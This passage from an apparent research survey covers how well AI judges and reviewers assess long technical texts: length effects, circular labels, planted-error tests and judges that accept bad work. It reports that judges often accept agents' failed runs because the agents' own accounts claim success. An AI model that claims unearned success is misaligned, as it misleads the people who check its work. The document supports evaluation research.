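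Chen and colleagues tested whether judges get worse as texts get longer. They split each dataset by length into four equal-sized groups and tested four of the stronger judges with plain instructions. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench, all four judges did better on the second-shortest group than on the shortest or the longest. Some judges did better on longer creative texts, and the medical reviews showed no clear pattern.

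Judges' agreement with experts therefore falls with length only for some kinds of document. The analysis can't isolate the effect of length, because long and short texts in the same dataset differ in other ways. In SurGE, for example, the longest surveys come from two automatic systems whose output averages 42,000 and 47,000 tokens, about twice the length of the human surveys. When Huang and colleagues controlled the content and varied the length, GPT-4o got worse at recognising texts with inserted errors as the texts got longer.

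Length can also affect the score itself. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), longer deep-research reports scored higher with both judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall, but its reports won only 52% of comparisons with reports of matching length, so much of its lead seems to have come from writing more. The judges may have been right to reward length, since a longer report may well contain more of what the reader needs. Only a comparison with experts could show how often it does.

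### Two answers that the judge overrated

In two cases from LongJudgeBench, Qwen3-Max, the model that did best overall, gave a high score to a long text that didn't answer the question.

The first question came from a user of Gaussian, a program for simulating molecules. The user wanted to apply an external electric field to a catalyst but did not know which direction to choose, because they did not know how the molecule would be oriented. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long. It explained Gaussian's electric field commands at length and also covered VASP, another simulation program, but spent only a few sentences on the field's direction. Qwen3-Max gave the answer 9.26 out of 10, and the human score was 5.87.

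The second user asked how Anthropic had implemented Streamable HTTP, a way for AI applications to exchange messages with outside tools. The answer, about 14,000 tokens, mostly described how Anthropic's Messages API delivers a model's response piece by piece. Both involve "streaming", and Qwen3-Max conflated them. It gave the answer 8.85, while the humans gave it 5.37.

The score gaps alone do not prove much, because a judge may score everything higher than humans do and still rank texts correctly. The judge's specific mistakes are more informative. A good rubric would probably have exposed the first answer's weakness, since an item such as "explains how to choose the field direction when the orientation is unknown" leaves little room to credit general background. The second mistake is harder to prevent, because avoiding it required knowing, or looking up, what Streamable HTTP is. If the same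 model had written the rubric, the rubric could have contained the same confusion.

### Why labels from another judge are circular

Expert labels are expensive, so some test sets use labels from language models instead. In *Long-form RewardBench*, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for the questions, chats and writing tasks, and used them to score answers from many models. The pipeline picked one answer as the winner and three with lower scores as losers. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the winner with each loser, and the case went into the test set only if Gemini judged the winner clearly better every time. No expert decided which answer was best, and only the mathematics cases have independent labels, based on whether the solution is correct.

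With labels like these, a high score shows that a judge agrees with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If both models overrate answers with a lot of background, as Qwen3-Max did in the Gaussian case, the label will favour such an answer, and a judge that avoids this mistake will be marked wrong. Chen and colleagues make the same objection, and add that the texts average only about 3,000 tokens. The second check by Gemini removes cases where the two models disagree, but not those where they make the same mistake.

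A model does not necessarily score well against labels it produced. GPT-4o scored only 60.9% on the test, well behind GPT-4.1. It had made the labels by scoring answers one at a time against detailed criteria, whereas the test required it to pick the best of several at once. Its judgments were therefore not consistent across the two methods.

Judges can agree more closely with each other than with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three human annotators rate AI-written legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each model's correlation with the average human score was between 0.16 and 0.33. These correlations must be low partly because the humans barely agreed with each other, which limits how closely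 any judge could match them. But each judge would have looked far more reliable if the models' scores had been used as the labels instead.

Expert labels can be affordable. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 to have annotators score the 640 reports in RealDeepResearch, or roughly $3.50 per report. Checking the facts in each report would have cost much more.

### Newer models

Agreement was higher in tests from October and November 2026, though these used different documents and labels. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to read two complete deep-research reports and choose the better one or declare a tie. It agreed with a human reviewer on 83.75% of 80 pairs. A more elaborate system, which checked the reports against detailed criteria and looked up important claims, agreed on 86.25%. The difference is only two pairs and could easily be due to chance.

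GPT-5.5 also seems less sensitive to order. Across 20 questions, swapping the order reversed its preference on a criterion in 6.3% of comparisons, versus 13.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 84% rests on the preferences of one reviewer, who was a member of the project team. Many of the pairs were also probably easy, since Wu and colleagues scored the systems that wrote the reports anywhere from 39 to 84 out of 100. The elaborate system recognised none of the seven ties. It agreed with the reviewer on 79% of pairs about reasoning but only 59% about evidence, which is a serious weakness when judging technical reports.

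A second experiment in *CompareDR* comes closer to a critique-and-revise loop. Wu and colleagues took 40 reports and wrote a better, a worse and an equally good version of each. Human reviewers confirmed the direction of every change. The judges then had to tell which version was which, and guessing would be right about a third of the time.

When GPT-5.5 scored each version relative to a fixed reference report, it was right in 41% of cases and recognised 30% of the improvements. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did no better when it scored each version separately against detailed criteria. When it used largely the same criteria to compare reports side by side, it was right in 65% of cases and recognised 80% of the improvements, but only 48% of the changes for the worse. These figures are somewhat inflated because Wu and colleagues chose the cut-off for "equal quality" using the same cases. A judge that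 usually picks the better of two unrelated reports may therefore still judge poorly whether a revision has helped.

*InsightPro* (2026), an early test of GPT-6 Astra, compared the model's scores with those of three experts on 72 research ideas. The average correlation was 0.59, about the same as the 0.57 between the experts. Weaker judges agreed with the experts less. But research ideas are much shorter than reports, and experts and judges alike agreed least on soundness, which matters most in a technical document.

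Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, used GPT-6 Astra to judge complete scientific papers. AI agents wrote follow-ups to 15 existing papers, and a scientist behind each original had specified in advance what a successful follow-up must contain. GPT-6 Astra checked the follow-ups, along with their code and logs, against rubrics based on those requirements. The scientists then read some of the follow-ups without knowing which agent had written them.

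In all 41 cases, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the scientists on whether the paper had met its goal. This is limited evidence of the judge's accuracy, because none of the 135 papers in the full test satisfied every requirement, and a judge that failed every paper could have done nearly as well. The scientists also named 133 major weaknesses. The rubrics covered 125 of these, and GPT-6 Astra's verdict matched the scientist's on 104 of those 125.

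Agreement was lowest on the broadest question, whether the new paper came near the original in scientific quality and impact. Lee and colleagues counted 73 separate criticisms in the scientists' answers. The rubrics covered 55 of them, and GPT-6 Astra agreed with 35, just under half of the total. Lee and colleagues had not designed the rubrics for this question, so the result depends as much on what the scientists had thought to write down beforehand as on the model.

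## How many planted errors do AI reviewers find in a technical paper?

Experts rarely disagree about whether a column of figures adds up, even though they often disagree about how good a report is. Testers make use of this by planting errors in a paper. They already know what is wrong with it, so nobody has to rate it as a whole.

In the most detailed test of 2026, the best systems found 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine-learning papers. They did much worse on some types of error, and other tests have produced far lower rates.

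### How to plant errors

Published tests differ in their details, but a careful one follows roughly these steps:

1. Choose sound papers that are newer than the training data of every model in the test. A model that saw the original in training might spot the change from memory. If a paper already has a serious flaw, a reviewer may report that flaw and get no credit.
2. Decide which types of error to plant and how severe they should be, and spread them evenly over the papers.
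3. Make each change small, and leave the evidence against it in place. In the engineer's sensor report, the tester could change the average error in the summary from 0.4 °C to 0.3 °C and leave 0.4 °C in the results table.
4. Check that each change really is an error and that a careful reader could detect it.
5. Keep a clean copy of every paper.
6. Run the reviewer on all the copies, without indicating which ones contain planted errors.
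7. Compare the reviewer's comments with the list of planted errors. Count an error as found only if a comment gives both its location and what is wrong.
8. Check each problem that the reviewer reports in the clean copies. Some will be real, because published papers contain errors of their own.

The altered copies give the detection rate, and the clean copies give the false-alarm share.

If the tester doesn't check that the errors are detectable, a low detection rate could mean that some were impossible to find. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, checked this for 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Two older models with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% with one that told them to cross-check numbers and figures. They found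 fewer errors when they received the paper's figures along with the text. Neither model reliably checked claims against the figures they described, and half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the models had never received.

### 357 errors in 30 preprints

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. The preprints were posted on two days in April and July 2026, after every model's training data ended. None was longer than 20 pages, and the median length was 13 pages in astrophysics and 9 in machine learning.

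Each paper had one clean copy and three altered copies. Every altered copy contained four errors, one of each type:

- **Citations:** the paper misrepresents a source. One altered sentence called a limit on the energy of cosmic rays a lower bound, when the cited work gives an upper bound.
- **Numerics:** numbers in the paper conflict. One altered passage reported a 200-fold speed-up that cut the computing time "from about 13 hours to 6 minutes". The original had 4 minutes.
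- **Mathematics:** a formula is wrong, for example because a sum has become a product.
- **General issues:** these range from typos to contradictions between sections. One altered paper appealed to "preliminary checks" that appeared nowhere in it.

Each type of error occurred once per paper at each of three severities: subtle, clear and blatant. A subtle numerical error changed 0.34 to 0.35 in an abstract. A blatant one divided a whole into parts of 40% and 75%. A language model proposed the changes, and a program rejected any that altered a citation label or stopped the document from compiling. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so the total was 357 errors instead of 360.

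Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve systems. Six were three models, each run with two different prompts: a one-sentence request for a journal referee's report, and nearly 6,000 words of instructions on what to check. These models read the paper in a single call. Two more systems were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same two prompts. It could also run code and download papers. The ninth was Skepthical, the team's own reviewer. The other three are publicly available. They are the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the first 15 pages, and two small models trained for reviewing.

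The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each system found, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it.

| System | Citations | Numerics | Mathematics | General issues | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60 / 64 |
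| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 29 / 34 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
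| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 9 / – | 53 / – | 50 / – | 51 / – | 41 / – |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 2 |
| PaperAudit-Bench | 0 / 0 | 7 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 2 / 3 |

The totals for the stronger systems have margins of error of about 5 to 9 points, so small differences between them mean little. The two small specialised models found almost none of the planted errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on.

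Most systems found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Excluding the two small models, the average detection rate for citation errors in machine learning papers rose from 21.5% for subtle errors to 51.9% for blatant ones. This pattern did not hold for general issues, where the systems found 71% of the subtle errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones, because the subtle errors included typos and the clear ones included contradictions between methods and results. A total that counts typos and contradictions equally can make a reviewer look more useful than it is.

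### Prompts, tools and cited papers

With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by about 50 percentage points in both fields. The long prompt narrowed this gap by helping the weaker models most. Gemini's total rose by 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning, while GPT-5.5's rose by 1 and 17.

The long prompt might have helped simply by naming the types of error to look for. To find out, Zubeldia and colleagues wrote a medium prompt that named the four types, with brief examples, but gave little guidance on how to check for them. These are the detection rates and false-alarm shares in astrophysics:

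| System | Short prompt (27 words) | Medium prompt (471 words) | Long prompt (5,946 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% found, 1.0% false | 53% found, 19.3% false | 53% found, 5.2% false |
| GPT-5.5 | 60% found, 8.7% false | 69% found, 17.1% false | 61% found, 3.4% false |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% found, 7.0% false | 21% found, 27.3% false | 37% found, 5.6% false |
| Claude Code | 29% found, 7.4% false | 53% found, 16.7% false | 61% found, 3.5% false |

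In astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found at least as many errors with the medium prompt as with the long one, but they raised many more false alarms. The long prompt's detailed instructions therefore seem to have been useful mainly for preventing false alarms. They did not have this effect in machine learning, where the single-call models had similar false-alarm shares with both prompts.

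Access to tools helped only when the agent used them. On astrophysics papers, Claude Code with the long prompt beat a single call to the same model by 12 points on numerics and 16 on mathematics. It wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers. With the short prompt, it only read each paper and replied, and it found fewer errors than the single call in both astrophysics and machine learning. On the machine learning papers, which had fewer equations and numbers to check, tools made no reliable difference even with the long prompt.

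Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did. Skepthical requires this step. One part picks out up to ten important claims that rest on other papers, downloads those papers, and has a model compare each claim with its source. It then looks for up to three more claims that seem suspicious. Other parts test equations with computer algebra and recalculate totals, percentages and ratios with ordinary code. Models from three developers also read the whole paper for general problems.

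In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors, and the next best system found 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, apparently because the other models' training had already covered the literature. General knowledge of the field was also enough to reject 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. But these easier errors accounted for only about a quarter of the single-call models' improvement between the two fields. A technical report that relies on internal documents or little-known standards is probably more like the astrophysics papers, so its judge should be required to read the sources.

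Even with compulsory retrieval, Skepthical missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics, mainly because it had not selected the altered claims for checking. Its specialised mathematics check also contributed less than the design suggests, finding only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical caught in astrophysics. The models reading the whole paper found most of the rest.

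Skepthical's overall lead over GPT-5.5 depends on which prompt GPT-5.5 is given. Skepthical found 71% of the planted errors in the astrophysics papers, against 61% for GPT-5.5 with the long prompt. With the medium prompt, GPT-5.5 found 69% in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning. Those results are statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's, but GPT-5.5 raised more false alarms. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, while single calls with the long prompt averaged $0.55 and about two minutes. Zubeldia and colleagues built both Skepthical and the test, although they fixed the system's design the day before the astrophysics papers appeared.

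### How many objections were false?

Zubeldia and colleagues call the false-alarm share a "false-positive rate". In astrophysics, it was below 9% for every system except the two small models. In machine learning, again leaving out the two small models, it was below 10% for six of the nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three single-call models with the long prompt. Skepthical's share was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning, and it reported about seven problems per paper.

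The share of false alarms can rise even when their number falls. In machine learning, the long prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false alarms from 12 to 9, but it also reduced the problems reported from 131 to 69, so the share rose from 9% to 13%.

Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections about general issues. Mathematical objections made up half of all false alarms in both fields. It would therefore be sensible for a critique-and-revise loop to require a worked derivation or calculation before the writer changes any mathematics.

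The false-alarm figures are less certain than the detection rates. They exclude vague or hedged comments, and they don't count a reported problem as false if the judges rated it ambiguous. The judges often disagreed about general issues, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.58, and nobody compared their decisions with a human's. Skepthical's own mathematics module classified which mathematical objections were false, and this may have favoured Skepthical.

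### Errors of omission

Many of the 100 errors Litvak planted in psychology papers were missing information. In a first version of the test, the errors were too obvious and the models found them easily. To make the test harder, Litvak also deleted key information, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure.

GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71, and a commercial service called Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times did not find more errors, but different models often caught different ones. Zubeldia and colleagues also saw this pattern. On citations and numerics, the findings of Skepthical and of Claude Code with the long prompt overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

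Pooling reviewers therefore finds more errors but produces many more comments to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments in total, about 364 per paper, presumably with many duplicates and an unknown number of false alarms.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. From one paper, Litvak had removed the information about preregistration (publishing a study plan in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors reported only the analyses that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about it.

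Omissions are hard to detect because they may leave nothing on the page that looks wrong. A reviewer can find mismatched averages in the engineer's summary and results table by comparing the two. But if someone deletes the sentence about recalibrating the sensor, the remaining text can still read well, and the reviewer has to know that a report of this kind should describe calibration. Litvak points to AbsenceBench, a test in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the shortened document.

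Most of the errors Zubeldia and colleagues planted were altered or added statements, so their higher detection rates are weak evidence about how well reviewers catch omissions. A rubric that lists what the document must contain might help, because the judge could then check for specific items, such as "states how often the sensor was recalibrated." Litvak did not test this, and a rubric can't help with an omission that its author didn't foresee.

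### Errors that undermine a paper's argument

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted errors meant to invalidate a paper's main claims, unlike a wrong digit in an abstract, which may not affect the conclusion. A language model listed the claims, then rewrote one or more passages for each claim to introduce a conceptual flaw that undermined it. Because the errors were based on the paper's own claims, the method did not need a fixed list of error types.

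Xi and colleagues then removed the easy errors. They gave each altered paper to a new instance of the model that had planted the error, told it that the paper contained an error, and discarded the error if the model found it. After this and other checks, 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors and 32% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4,025 remained. The final test used 713 altered papers, each with one error.

Five models from 2025 could each name up to ten suspicious passages per paper. GPT-5 did best, identifying a passage with a planted error in 39.1% of the papers, but its first choice was right in only 9.0%. Xi and colleagues had removed the errors that models found easily, so the 39.1% figure doesn't estimate how many serious errors GPT-5 would find in ordinary papers.

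In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) made 391 faulty copies of 133 papers by breaking the links between results, conclusions and findings. Some edits turned a correlation into a causal claim. Others weakened a result until it no longer supported the conclusion, or added a conclusion that no experiment supported. Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 control copies in which they changed only things like spelling, wording or layout.

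Even the harmless edits in the control copies changed the reviews a lot. On a scale where 1 means that two reviews make exactly the same points, the overlap between reviews of an original and of its control copy ranged from 0.27 to 0.57. A new criticism that appears after an error is planted may therefore have nothing to do with the error. Dycke and Gurevych found no significant average change in the reviews beyond what the harmless edits caused.

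*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used 115 papers from this dataset to test whether reviews mention the planted error itself. Its AI reviewer, also called ProReviewer, chooses which section to read next and keeps a log of claims to verify and questions to resolve. Every criticism in the final review must refer to entries in the log. Using a model with 8 billion parameters, it found 27% of the errors. The best competing system found 21% with a model about fifty times as large.

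Some of the missed errors were in ProReviewer's log but not in its review. The 27% comes from a much weaker model than those Zubeldia and colleagues tested, so it doesn't show how many of the same errors the strongest models of 2026 would find.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may differ from the ones authors make. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for real errors in 2,500 published AI papers. The checker searched for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and a second call to the model removed likely false alarms. It reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.7 per paper.

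The team then checked all 316 reported mistakes in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, so 16.8% were false alarms. They considered 86 of the 263 substantive, meaning the mistake could affect results or seriously mislead readers. One mistake invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results. Many false alarms came from unusual notation or faulty conversion of the PDF to text. In one paper, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting formula.

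Measuring a detection rate requires errors that the testers already know about, so Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them. If it finds real errors at the same rate, and 83% of its reports are correct, the average paper contains about 6.5 objective mistakes (4.66 reports per paper × 0.832 ÷ 0.60). This estimate is rough, but it shows why testers can't treat every objection to a copy without planted errors as a false alarm.

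The checker also suggested corrections for 207 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of the corrections were right. A loop that applied them all automatically would have made 50 bad corrections, even though each one addressed a real mistake.

The estimate of 6.5 assumes that planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones, which nobody has established. Litvak planted errors evenly across categories, but authors probably make some kinds of mistake much more often than others. If models are worst at finding the most common kinds, tests with planted errors will overstate how well they find real ones. *FLAWS* may have the opposite bias, because it keeps only errors that a model has already missed. Dycke and Gurevych argue that a reviewer that fails on their planted errors will also fail on real papers, but that one that succeeds may still fail on real papers.

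Copying mistakes people have made can make planted errors more realistic. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) bases its artificial errors on corrections published by newspapers. An organisation that keeps earlier drafts of its technical reports, or lists of corrections to them, could base planted errors on those. It should also plant them in reports of its usual length, since Zubeldia and colleagues' results apply only to papers of up to 20 pages.

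### Who decides whether an error was found?

In most of these tests, a language model compared the reviewer's comments with the planted errors. This is easier than judging a paper, because the model has a description of each error and only has to decide whether a comment refers to it. Zubeldia and colleagues used three judges from different developers, and the judges' first verdicts were unanimous in 93.5% of cases. They showed no sign of favouring reviews by models from their own developer.

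Human checks also mostly agreed with the automated decisions. For one astrophysics paper, a member of Zubeldia and colleagues' team assessed the same 132 cases without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with them in 127. In the other five, the judges credited a detection that the human rejected, so the paper's detection rate was 34.8% by the judges' count and 31.1% by the human's. Agreement was 92.1% in Alharbi's check of 63 decisions, and Xi and colleagues' automatic method matched their annotators in 246 of 253 cases. Litvak only spot-checked the matching.

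The tests also differ in what counts as a match. Alharbi required a comment to identify both the place and the nature of the error, while Xi and colleagues accepted any passage that overlapped enough with the error. A model could therefore get credit in *FLAWS* for pointing to the right paragraph for the wrong reason. This is another reason not to rank systems by detection rates from different tests.

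Some planted errors are not real errors. Annotators judged 110 of 118 errors from *FLAWS* to be valid, and about 90% of Dycke and Gurevych's edits to have damaged the paper's soundness. At those rates, even a perfect reviewer would appear to miss 7% to 10% of the planted errors.

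## Why do judges accept work that should be rejected?

In most published tests, judges are much more likely to pass bad work than to fail good work. This tendency, called over-acceptance, shows up as a high acceptance rate on good work and a low rejection rate on bad work.

When most of the work is good, overall accuracy can hide a judge's failure to reject flawed work, since even a judge that passes everything is usually right. Measuring accuracy separately on sound and flawed work shows how little a lenient judge filters out. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of sound paragraphs and rejects 25% of flawed ones. If 75 of 1,000 paragraphs are flawed, 6% of the paragraphs it passes are flawed, compared with 7.5% of the original set. If half the paragraphs were flawed, 44% of those it passed would be flawed.

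### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

The rates in this example are close to those reported in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged all the feedback, labelling each comment valid or invalid. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's program, the test results and the feedback writer's corrected program. Experts labelled the comments written by six of the models and found about 7.5% of them invalid, because they gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't there.

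Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%). Because so few comments were invalid, those rates imply an overall accuracy of only about 82%, which is lower than a judge would get by accepting every comment. The judges also made many of the same mistakes, with more than a quarter of the invalid comments accepted by all 14 judges and only 2% rejected by all of them.

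Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of a model's comments are valid without having experts label them all. A single judge's estimate could be off by up to 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of all 14 judges was off by up to 14.8 points, partly because almost a tenth of the verdicts were missing or unusable. Repairing the data cut the vote's maximum error to 4.8 points.

Their first remedy was a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, but the veto still passed 69% of the invalid comments. Its estimate is good because its two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. In 1,000 typical comments, it would pass about 52 invalid ones and fail about 42 valid ones, so the number passed would be only about 10 too high, even though about 94 verdicts would be wrong.

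The second remedy was a regression, which assumes that the share of comments a judge passes depends on how many are valid and on the judge's two rates. With 14 writers and 14 judges, it estimates 42 unknowns from 196 observed pass shares, using expert labels for some of the writers to anchor the estimates. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one writer reduced it to the same level as the best vote, and labels for five reduced it to 1.2 points. The 1.2 is not directly comparable with the veto's 2.8, because it is an average over tests with only one writer left to check, while the 2.8 is the worst result among six writers.

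Both remedies estimate how much of a model's output is good, but a critique-and-revise loop has to judge one particular text. The regression doesn't help with that, and the veto helps only a little. The test was also limited to short comments and models from 2025 or earlier.

### Failed tasks that look finished

Newer judges do better, but most still lean towards acceptance. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs by computer-using agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer or phone. Three annotators labelled each run a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judge saw the last five screenshots, the agent's written reasoning and its list of actions.

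Sun and colleagues also put together a harder set of 284 runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. Many were failures that read like successes. The table shows results for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Good runs accepted | Bad runs rejected | Good runs accepted, hard set | Bad runs rejected, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
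| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |

Across all 27 judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. Failures made up 57% of the runs, so there were more chances to accept wrongly than to reject wrongly. That imbalance is too small to explain a ratio of three to one, but it explains a good part of the ratio for Claude Opus 4.8, which wrongly accepted failures and wrongly rejected successes at almost equal rates.

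To see what the judges relied on, Sun and colleagues changed parts of the input. Changing which screenshots the judge saw moved average accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered it by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. For comparison, running the same judge twice on the same input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts.

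Sun and colleagues conclude that judges accept failed runs because they follow the agent's own account, which often ends by claiming success. Their experiment gives stronger evidence that judges rely on this account than that doing so makes them accept failed runs. Judges clearly depend on the text, but they became less accurate without it, which means much of it was true. Removing the reasoning while keeping the actions reduced performance by only 1.8 points, which suggests that a plain record of what the agent did provides much of the useful information. A direct test would be to delete the closing claim of success from a failed run and check whether the judge changes its verdict.

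Voting barely helped here. The top three judges together beat the best single judge by about a point, because they tended to misjudge the same runs. Training helped more. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 98.9% of the good runs and rejected 59.9% of the bad ones. After training on runs where strong judges had agreed, and then on failures that looked like successes, it accepted 86.6% and rejected 86.0%. Some of this change came from the model becoming stricter about everything, but the average of the two rates also rose, from 79.4% to 86.3%.

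*SLMJury* found a similar tendency to accept wrong answers in small models that judged answers to mathematics, science and general questions, even though each judge had the correct answer. For the best three judges, 60% to 65% of the errors were wrong acceptances. Some judges also did worse when they reasoned at length. Qwen2.5-3B judged 96.0% of answers correctly on one mathematics set when it had to reply at once, but 85.5% when it could reason first. Its errors were concentrated on answers with partly correct working and a wrong result, where it followed the plausible steps to the wrong conclusion.

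### Reports that vouch for themselves

A technical report gives a judge even less independent evidence than a computer task does. The judge usually has only the author's account, with no screenshots to compare it against. If the author writes "We recalibrated the sensor before each set of readings," the judge can't see what happened in the laboratory, but it can check whether the results table is consistent with regular calibration or whether the report includes a calibration log. If it checks neither, a false claim of calibration will score as well as a true one.

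Statements such as "the results confirm that the sensor meets its specification" carry the same risk as an agent's closing claim. It makes sense to give the judge the data, code or logs behind the report and have it treat statements about checks and successes as claims to verify. Nobody has shown that the results from computer tasks also hold for reports, where success is harder to define. But at least one case in LongJudgeBench looks similar: Qwen3-Max scored the long answer about Gaussian far above the human rating.

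Sun and colleagues suggest explicitly telling the judge to verify that the task is complete, but they did not test this. Alharbi used a comparable cross-checking prompt on scientific papers, and the models still missed most of the planted errors.

### Do errors or famous authors change a paper's score?

Alharbi's August 2026 audit also compared the models' scores with those of human reviewers, who had given clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10, borderline ones 5.4 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. Reading the text alone, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Adding the figures raised the scores, by up to 0.9 points for Qwen, although both models had found fewer errors with figures than without.

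The audit did not measure whether planted errors lower a paper's score. Alharbi checked the reviews of the altered papers for mentions of the errors but did not compare the altered papers' scores with those of the clean copies.

Dycke and Gurevych did make that comparison with their faulty papers. The scores, like the text of the reviews, did not change significantly in response to the flaws for any of the twelve AI reviewers they tested, including systems using GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. To check that their method could detect a reaction, they also created artificial reviews that mentioned the flaw and gave a lower score, and the method detected these easily. All twelve reviewers are now old, and no comparable result exists for the strongest models of late 2026.

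Author identity made no difference in Alharbi's audit. Qwen2.5-VL's scores averaged 7.43 when the authors were hidden, 7.44 when they appeared to work at highly ranked institutions and 7.38 when they appeared to work at obscure ones. Pixtral-Large's scores were just as stable. However, the obscure institutions were invented, so the models had no existing associations with them.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment with real universities, did find an effect. GPT-4o-mini assessed ten papers from a leading general science journal under made-up author names. In the physical, biological and social sciences, it gave lower quality scores to papers attributed to Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus than to the same papers attributed to Harvard or Stanford. The effect of affiliation on recommendations to reject was smaller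 and mostly not robust. Showing any author at all reduced those recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of their usual rate.

*Justice in Judgment* (2025) gives examples of reviews that mention an author's affiliation. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite often cited a weaker institution as a concern, while QwQ-32B sometimes praised a stronger one and sometimes overcompensated by giving the weaker one the higher score. So prestige affects some judges and not others. Hiding authors' identities is an easy precaution, but deleting their names may not be enough. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of Howell and colleagues' ten papers after the team removed the names, and they had to alter the titles and abstracts to prevent this.

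### What causes the lean towards acceptance?

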